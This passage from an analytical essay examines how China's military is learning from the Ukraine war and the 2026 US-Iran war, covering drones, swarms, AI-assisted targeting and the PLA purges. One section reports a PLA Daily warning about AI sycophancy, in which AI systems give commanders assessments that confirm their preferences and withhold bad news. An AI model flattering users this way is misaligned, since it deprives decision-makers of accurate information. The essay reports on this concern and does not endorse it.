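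*Autonomous Battlefield*, a Jamestown Foundation study (Cheung and McReynolds, 2025), compared Chinese military and technical writing from different stages of the war. In 2022 and 2023, Chinese writers mainly discussed drones as scouts and jamming as the defence against them. By 2024 they were describing cheap FPV drones as precise anti-tank weapons and recommending layered defences combining radar, jamming, lasers and microwaves. The *PLA Daily* and the state news agency Xinhua reported on Russia's fibre-optic drones, one of which had destroyed an American-made Abrams tank.

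Some of the writers wanted to make AI the core of future drone forces, while others thought it should mainly help to coordinate defences and identify incoming drones. According to Cheung and McReynolds, Chinese experts also took Russia's use of the Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone as proof that swarm tactics work in combat. But the Shahed's success is weak evidence for AI-enabled swarms, because the drones do not need to coordinate with one another. In its basic form, a Shahed flies to coordinates set before launch, and a large group of them overloads air defences by number.

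The most detailed evidence on how quickly the PLA acts on such observations comes from *Learning Without Bleeding* (2026), a study by Lilly Min-Chen Lee and Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. A South China Morning Post article on the study, which the Russian state outlet InoSMI translated as *Китай штудирует украинский конфликт как учебник. Опыт России очень помог* (2026), describes its method. Lee and Bondar examined more than 90 Chinese-language items from 45 publications, dated between July 2022 and August 2026. They tracked five innovations: attacks by uncrewed boats, fibre-optic FPV drones, FPV drones that intercept other drones, surprise attacks on distant airfields, and the organisation of drone units. For each, they looked for its first use in combat, the first Chinese analysis of it, and the first public sign of related PLA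 training or equipment.

Chinese analysts usually described a new tactic within four months, but changes to training, equipment and organisation generally took a year or more. The fastest response followed Operation Spiderweb on 1 June 2025, when Ukraine used drones launched from inside Russia to hit strategic bomber bases. Four and a half months later, a PLA brigade practised repelling a drone attack, with more than 20 drone operators taking part. The navy was much slower. Its first known exercise against uncrewed boats took place in August 2025, 35 months after the first Ukrainian sea drone washed ashore near Sevastopol. By April 2026, frigates from the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, were firing live ammunition at such boats.

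These intervals are only rough measures of learning. Chinese state television did not mention Ukraine in its reports on the brigade's exercise, so Lee and Bondar inferred the connection with Spiderweb, and the brigade may have planned the exercise for other reasons. The PLA could also have trained in secret before its first public exercise. Still, the pattern across the cases is hard to explain if the PLA was ignoring the war. Its response looks faster than its response to Desert Storm, when new training took more than four years, but that training was for the whole army, and an exercise by one brigade is a much smaller change.

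Much of the Chinese research took the viewpoint of the side under attack. Designers of air defences and harbour protection studied Ukraine's strikes on Russian ships and airfields as a preview of what China might face. China applied lessons about defence to new equipment fastest. Chinese companies and the armed forces have publicly displayed guns, missiles, lasers and microwave weapons for use against drones, though these may be far from service with ordinary units. China's air-defence specialists had also put protection first after the Gulf War.

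The PLA is also changing what it teaches. On 30 September 2026, its Army Engineering University opened a faculty for uncrewed and intelligent systems, one of several new institutions and programmes in the field. Wood and Kite (2025), analysts writing for the US Army, found that observing Ukraine had led the PLA to see the large-scale use of drones as critical in future wars. Experts who spoke to The Cipher Brief attributed China's recent advances in drones to the war in Ukraine, military competition with the United States, and preparation for a conflict over Taiwan.

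Progress among ordinary units appears uneven. The Star's *How are Chinese infantry units training to survive drone-filled battlefields?* (2026) reports that brigades are experimenting with their own counter-drone measures and that analysts worry about duplicated effort. If so, the PLA is not planning in the orderly way that Wuthnow's forecasters assumed. But some duplication may be worthwhile, since Ukraine's forces adapted quickly partly because many units and companies tried different things at once.

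The PLA may also have better access to this war than it had to the Gulf War. ISW (2026) notes that the PLA has sent officers to Ukraine to draw tactical lessons. It also discusses reports that China trained Russian soldiers, some of whom then returned to the front. ISW suggests that the PLA could be using these soldiers to test its own tactics. If the reports are true, China has a partial substitute for the combat experience it lacks. Lee and Bondar consider that lack a serious limit because the PLA has to test new ideas without fighting an enemy.

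### Cheap drones and expensive swarms

ISW's *Lessons-learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) is more critical, arguing that the PLA's earlier investments are skewing what it learns. Before 2022 the PLA had put money and prestige into AI-enabled swarms and large, sophisticated drones. An organisation linked to the PLA applied for a patent on swarm technology as early as 2009, and in 2021 the PLA identified swarms as an area where it might surpass the United States. Its large drones, such as the Wing Loong-2, resemble the American MQ-9 Reaper and are meant to fly long missions and return. The war in Ukraine has instead favoured simple drones that are cheap enough to lose in huge numbers.

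ISW found signs of this bias in *PLA Daily* articles from March 2026. One commentary praised Rubikon, a Russian centre for drone warfare, for connecting frontline experience with the development of new forces, but did not mention its use of cheap drones. Another argued that uncrewed warfare does not necessarily lower the material cost of war, and cited multimillion-dollar American aircraft. A third article predicted that AI-driven swarms would be the next stage and overcome the jamming that limits drones in Ukraine. *Quelles sont les leçons de la guerre en Ukraine* (Bloj, 2026) also reports that the Chinese military sees Ukraine as a "transitional phase" before the large-scale use of AI and swarms.

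The PLA's purchases suggest something similar. In March 2026 state television showed a system called Atlas, with launchers that each carry 48 drones and command vehicles that can each coordinate 96. A large drone called Jiutian is meant to release smaller ones in flight, though the claims about it deserve caution. Chinese sources cited by ISW say it can coordinate 100 small drones, while an online report cited by Cheung and McReynolds describes it launching 200 in a battlefield test in Syria.

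Some of ISW's evidence is less convincing. It cites China's conversion of more than 200 obsolete J-6 fighters into one-way attack drones as a sign that China still believes in swarms. But automatic flight controls do not make these aircraft a swarm, and they are closer to the disposable weapons that ISW says the PLA neglects. ISW also says its study covers some recent publications, purchases and exercises, and acknowledges that the PLA's approach may prove better.

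The PLA has a geographic reason to use drones differently from Ukraine. Most FPV drones cannot fly across the Taiwan Strait, but a ship or large aircraft could carry a swarm close to the island. ISW expects the PLA to use swarms to exhaust air defences so that its missiles can get through. The Center for a New American Security warns in a report, described by Asia Times, that Chinese swarms could overwhelm American forces near Taiwan unless those forces have far more counter-drone weapons. Swarms could therefore suit the opening of a war over Taiwan better than the drones commonly used in Ukraine. Cheap FPV drones would matter more after a landing, when Chinese troops might face the long urban fight that Wuthnow described.

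The conclusions of ISW and CSIS are more compatible than they appear, because the PLA can quickly learn to defend its bases against cheap drones while still buying expensive ones for its own attacks. ISW lists three signs that would show a deeper change: frequent use of FPV drones in exercises, large-scale operator training, and FPV companies inside ordinary brigades. The exercise that followed Spiderweb, which had about 20 operators, falls well short of that.

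### Who would be allowed to decide

Xi Jinping's purges have made it riskier for officers to argue for a change of course. ISW counts more than 100 senior figures whom Xi has expelled from the PLA since 2022, about 60 per cent of them from operational rather than political posts. The purges have reduced the CMC from seven members to two, including Xi. Those purged include Zhang Youxia, a CMC vice-chairman and veteran of the 1979 war with Vietnam, whom Wuthnow named in 2022 as a leader who might take a close interest in Russia's campaign. ISW argues that an officer who departs from established policy now gives investigators a possible pretext for prosecution, which would discourage officers from saying that years of investment in swarms were a mistake.

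Chinese military writers still publish some criticism of the PLA. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that writers in the *PLA Daily* consider drone warfare too fast for China's chain of command. They pointed to Delta, the software that gives Ukrainian units a shared picture of the battlefield. American analysts doubt that the party will let junior officers act on such information without asking superiors. In *Peace Disease*, Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) also list mission command, in which commanders set a goal and subordinates decide how to reach it, among the PLA's likely wartime weaknesses.

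Kania had suggested that AI might appeal to Chinese commanders who distrust their subordinates. Swarms may appeal to them partly for this reason, since an Atlas vehicle coordinating 96 drones would leave far fewer decisions to junior soldiers than 96 FPV pilots would.

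## The 2026 Iran war compared with the Gulf War

The 2026 Iran war is much closer than the war in Ukraine to what Chinese officers watched in 1991. The United States again led an air campaign against a country on the Persian Gulf, and again relied on a new technology, this time AI that helped its staffs find targets and plan strikes. Chinese officers have also watched the war in Ukraine, but that is a long land war between two other armies, fought increasingly with drones that people steer.

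The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026 with strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many other officials and commanders. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, the same length of time that the coalition bombed Iraq before its ground offensive. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but by 8 July another ceasefire had failed, as Turse reported in *Another Trump Ceasefire With Iran Crumbles* (2026). According to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026), peace talks remained stalled on 7 December. The two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, and Iran claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz.

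### What AI contributed to the bombing

Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, describes the American systems in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. The main one was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combined intelligence from many sources, identified possible targets and ranked them. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, added what Brennan calls a reasoning layer. A third program, Anduril's Lattice, combined sensor data.

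Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that AI tools could cut tasks from hours or days to seconds. DefenseScoop quotes him as adding, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Another American commander credited AI with getting intelligence on threats to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes.

These claims come from the commanders who ran the campaign, and they concern the speed of staff work rather than the effect of the bombs. Cooper also called the opening assault nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 assault on Iraq, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). But the number of targets a force can hit also depends on how many aircraft and weapons it has. After Desert Storm, the GAO found that the Pentagon and manufacturers had exaggerated what some of the new weapons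 achieved, and a similar audit might find that some of the claims for Maven are exaggerated too.

The campaign also had serious failures. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab, killing 156 civilians, 120 of them children. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites media reports that attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, though the Pentagon has not released its own findings. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and Iran was still fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, told O'Connor that American leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

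### What Chinese writers saw in the war

A commentary in the *PLA Daily* called the campaign a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare. Liu Zhen reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that the commentator considered it the first war in which a military had used AI across the whole cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning strikes and assessing the results. Chinese strategists had been writing about intelligentized warfare for years without a war to cite as an example. The commentator treated the Iran war as practical proof and urged the PLA to adopt AI faster.

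Tye Graham, a retired US Army officer, surveyed the wider Chinese discussion in Breaking Defense's *What China’s PLA says it is learning from the Iran war*. Most of the lessons he found were reinforcing, in Wuthnow's sense. Xu Fangming, of the PLA's Academy of Military Science, wrote that the war had sped up a shift from "human-led linear killing" to AI-enabled "kill webs". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage. In a kill web, information can take another route if the enemy destroys a link. PLA writers had proposed such webs before the war.

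Kuang Lasheng, another researcher at the academy, was more cautious about the software. Kuang argued that American AI could work quickly because years of spying, technical surveillance and rehearsal had supplied it with data, and that even powerful algorithms are of little use when the information is wrong or old. Chinese specialists had already said that a shortage of usable data was a basic obstacle to military AI. If Kuang is right, getting good data would be harder for China than writing its own version of Maven.

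PLA researchers Tian Kaiyuan and Wang Jianfei, from the same academy, also studied the Iranian side, describing how Iran used inexpensive drones to make its enemies fire far more expensive interceptors. *Chinese Lessons from the US-Israel-Iran War in 2026* (Kumar, 2026) reports that American forces used nearly 80 of one type of interceptor in 12 days, roughly a year's production. China, which has much more industry than Iran, could try to exhaust American defences around Taiwan in the same way, but Chinese bases would be exposed to the same tactic. Writers linked to the PLA Air Force recommended mixing advanced systems with cheap ones, and a companion article called for cheaper interceptors.

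This interest in cheap weapons is only weak evidence against ISW's view that the PLA tends to overlook them because, as Graham acknowledges, the publications do not prove any formal change in doctrine, force structure or procurement. Many of the writers also held their views before the war, so they had a reason to see it as confirmation.

Some lessons of the Iran war do not concern AI. In *Desert Storm Made the PLA. What is the Iran War Making?*, Heiles, a US Navy commander, argues that the most important lessons are about shipping. Insurers began cancelling war-risk cover in the Gulf within 72 hours, and about 750 vessels were stranded there. China had been importing 40 to 45 per cent of its crude oil through Hormuz. A war over Taiwan could likewise stop traffic through the Strait of Malacca, and a navy cannot force insurers to cover ships. The Gulf War taught the PLA little about the sea,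 so if the Iran war changes Chinese strategy, the change may have more to do with oil and shipping than with AI.

### Xi's call for AI and the worry about flattery

On 30 July 2026, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, that the armed forces should make more use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and gradually build an intelligent military system. He spoke five months after the first strikes on Iran, much as Jiang had spoken about the PLA's weaknesses in 1991, five months after Desert Storm began. But Jiang said the PLA lagged far behind, while Xi said it had become much more modern and capable since 2012. Xinhua's account of the session, *Xi Focus* (2026), doesn't mention Iran, and Xi tied the work to goals he had set before the war for the PLA's centenary in 2027.

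Xinhua doesn't mention a new strategic guideline either. This is only weak evidence that the CMC has not adopted one, because party leaders can keep such decisions secret. For example, the guideline that Yang Shangkun's meeting discussed in the early 1990s was never circulated below the military regions. It is also early to expect a new guideline. Nine months after Desert Storm began, the CMC was still 15 months from adopting the 1993 guideline.

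The PLA has been careful to say that AI will not take over command. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 *PLA Daily* articles published since 2018 for key phrases. Articles stating that a human commander has final authority over AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles on AI in general also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the claim became only slightly more common relative to coverage of AI. Since the CMC controls the newspaper, these figures reflect the official position rather than what officers believe.

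Liu Zhen's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* (2026) describes a 9 June *PLA Daily* article that warned of a different danger, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear even when the facts are against it. A commander who already favours a plan might receive an assessment that supports it and never see the alternatives. The article called this a "severe threat" at a time when the military was relying more on automated systems.

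Human staffs can flatter commanders too. In his essay for CSIS's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military*, Thomas Christensen of Columbia University warns that newly promoted generals will have a strong incentive to send Xi only good news. An AI system that also left out bad news would make it even harder for such news to reach him.

### The case for a second 1991

Kumar argues that American wars in the Persian Gulf have consistently changed how the PLA thinks about war. He probably overstates the role of the 2003 invasion of Iraq in creating China's joint commands, since joint operations had nominally been the PLA's main form of fighting since 1993. But the dates support a weaker version of his argument, because the CMC changed its guideline in 1993 and again in 2004, both times within two years of an American attack on Iraq.

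The Iran war also gives advocates of intelligentized warfare a real campaign to cite, as Desert Storm did for Zhang Zhen in 1992. In the Iran war, the PLA's most powerful likely opponent used AI on a large scale. Most of the advocates' ideas are older than the war, but that doesn't matter much, since the idea of joint operations was also older than Desert Storm.

This argument rules out the simple objection that the PLA cannot be experiencing a shock like that of 1991 because it already believed AI was important in war. The comparison has to be more detailed.

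| | Gulf War, 1991 | Iran war, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the technology visibly did | Guided bombs hit far more often than unguided ones | AI sped up targeting, but its effect on the outcome is hard to isolate |
| How far behind the PLA was | Far behind in weapons and equipment | Well equipped, but short of combat experience |
| Existing doctrine | A guideline for local wars that did not explain how to fight them | Years of writing on intelligentized warfare, with no agreed definition as late as 2021 |
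| Result | The coalition freed Kuwait in six weeks | The war remained unsettled after nine months |
| Chinese leadership | The party was split until 1992 | Xi dominates the party but has purged much of the high command |

In 1991 analysts could count how many guided bombs hit a bridge. Maven's contribution in 2026 is harder to observe, because it worked inside headquarters and produced a list of targets that people then used aircraft to strike. Chinese officers can see that the Americans struck an enormous number of targets, but they have to rely on American commanders' statements about how much AI contributed. A sceptic in the PLA could attribute the result to good intelligence and a large air force.

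The war's result also gives sceptics an argument. Ewers and Schiffer say in *What the Iran War Taught China About Fighting the United States* that the US military met all its objectives, but that Iran only had to survive and make the war expensive. They suggest that China could put similar pressure on Taiwan without invading, by using a quarantine at sea, cyberattacks and financial measures. In 1991 the winning side's methods were the obvious ones to copy, and the PLA took few lessons from Iraq beyond its use of mobile missile launchers. This time Chinese officers can cite the American campaign in support of AI, or Iran's example in support of cheap drones or a blockade.

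### Good weapons and little experience

The biggest difference between the two cases is the PLA's own position. Heiles thinks the Iran war will not lead to another wholesale overhaul because "the PLA has already done that work". China now has stealth fighters, advanced long-range missiles and a navy of more than 400 ships, as Ma notes in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (2026).

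Ma's article covers "Peace Disease", a November 2026 study by Jones and colleagues of how well the PLA would use this equipment. China's last major war was against Vietnam in 1979, and it fought rather badly. Its air force last shot down a crewed aircraft in 1967. Exercises are supposed to make up for this inexperience, but many follow a script, and some units falsify their training. Heavily scripted pilot training has been mocked in Chinese studies as "nanny-style", and one Chinese scholar complained of too little "smell of gunpowder".

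The study also found that the PLA could struggle with dynamic targeting, or quickly finding and hitting targets that weren't planned in advance. Foreign observers told the researchers that China's air force is much better at hitting stationary targets. Dynamic targeting is one of the tasks where a system like Maven should help most, so this weakness gives the PLA a specific reason to want one. But the PLA would still have to train the software on data from exercises that are often predictable or too easy.

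Jones and colleagues deliberately looked for weaknesses because they thought other research focused too much on Chinese strengths. They also say that any military, including the American one, would face serious difficulties in a war with another major power. Their findings still matter for the comparison. In 1991 the PLA could see that it needed better weapons, and it could eventually buy or build them, but it can't get experience that way. If Biddle is right that skill multiplies the effect of technology, new AI systems will be less useful to the PLA without that experience.

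### Purges and party unity

*The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) lists the generals and lieutenant generals purged or possibly purged between 2022 and 24 February 2026, four days before the war began. The party had officially purged 36. Another 65 were missing or possibly purged, which the researchers inferred from their absence at important meetings, so the often-quoted total of 101 is partly an estimate. Of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or became one later, 41 were among the 101. Confirmed appointees filled only 11 of 52 key posts, and acting or interim leaders filled another 23.

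Daily operations went on much as before, and the PLA was more active around Taiwan and Japan in 2025 than in 2024. Larger exercises seem to have been disrupted. In 2024 the PLA launched two big exercises around Taiwan, each within three or four days of the events that provoked it. In 2025 the delays were 19 days for the first exercise and 12 for the second. Lin and colleagues think the missing commanders are the likely reason, though the delays could also have been political.

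In September 2026 the Politburo expelled Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the former chief of the Joint Staff Department, from the party and the military. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that five of the Central Military Commission's seven seats were still empty, although dozens of second-line officers had moved into key posts below the commission. James Char, a scholar in Singapore, did not expect the party to fill the seats before its congress in late 2027.

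The PLA's high command was also purged around the time of the Gulf War. In the CSIS collection, John Culver of the Brookings Institution compares Xi's campaign with the years from 1989 to 1992, when the party replaced six of seven regional commanders and the CMC shrank from ten members to four. Culver judges that Xi's purges have gone further. A purged high command is therefore one of the closest similarities between 1991 and 2026. China adopted its new strategy only after the earlier upheaval had ended.

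But Fravel's theory is about divisions in the party, not purges of officers. Today there is no sign of an open dispute like the one over economic policy before 1992. The diplomats and analysts the Straits Times consulted think the purges have probably strengthened Xi's hold on the PLA. Outsiders see little of what happens at the top, though, and the *PLA Daily* accused Zhang and Liu Zhenli of undermining the party's leadership of the military. Even so, Xi has been able to remove almost all of his top generals, which makes him look dominant, though not necessarily secure.

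The party therefore probably meets Fravel's condition of unity, but its unity may not have the benefit he describes. He argues that unity lets party leaders leave strategy to senior officers, as they did in 1992. Xi has removed most of the officers who might do that work now, and those who remain have reason to be careful. Fravel calculates in the CSIS collection that the purges have affected about 52 per cent of the PLA's 176 leadership posts. He expects rebuilding to take time because officers normally serve three to five years in one grade before promotion.

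Lim thinks Xi's distrust of his commanders led both to the purges and to the turn to AI, which Xi hopes can make up for them. This explanation cannot explain how the turn began, since the PLA was holding seminars on AlphaGo in 2016 and the current round of purges did not start until around 2023. It could help explain why Xi is willing to press ahead with AI while so many command posts lack permanent leaders.

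Fravel's other condition is a shift in the conduct of warfare. The *PLA Daily* commentator says one has happened, but most of the researchers Graham surveyed saw known trends developing further. Their view fits a minor revision like that of 2004 better than a new strategy like that of 1993. The CMC could make a similar revision for AI by replacing "informationized" with "intelligentized" in the guideline.

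A larger change could still come if Xi imposes a new strategy without much help from his officers, as Mao did in 1964, or once he has a high command he trusts. The 1993 guideline came three months after a party congress. Wuthnow, writing in the CSIS collection, expects the next generation of generals to be better educated and more comfortable with technology than the men Xi has removed.
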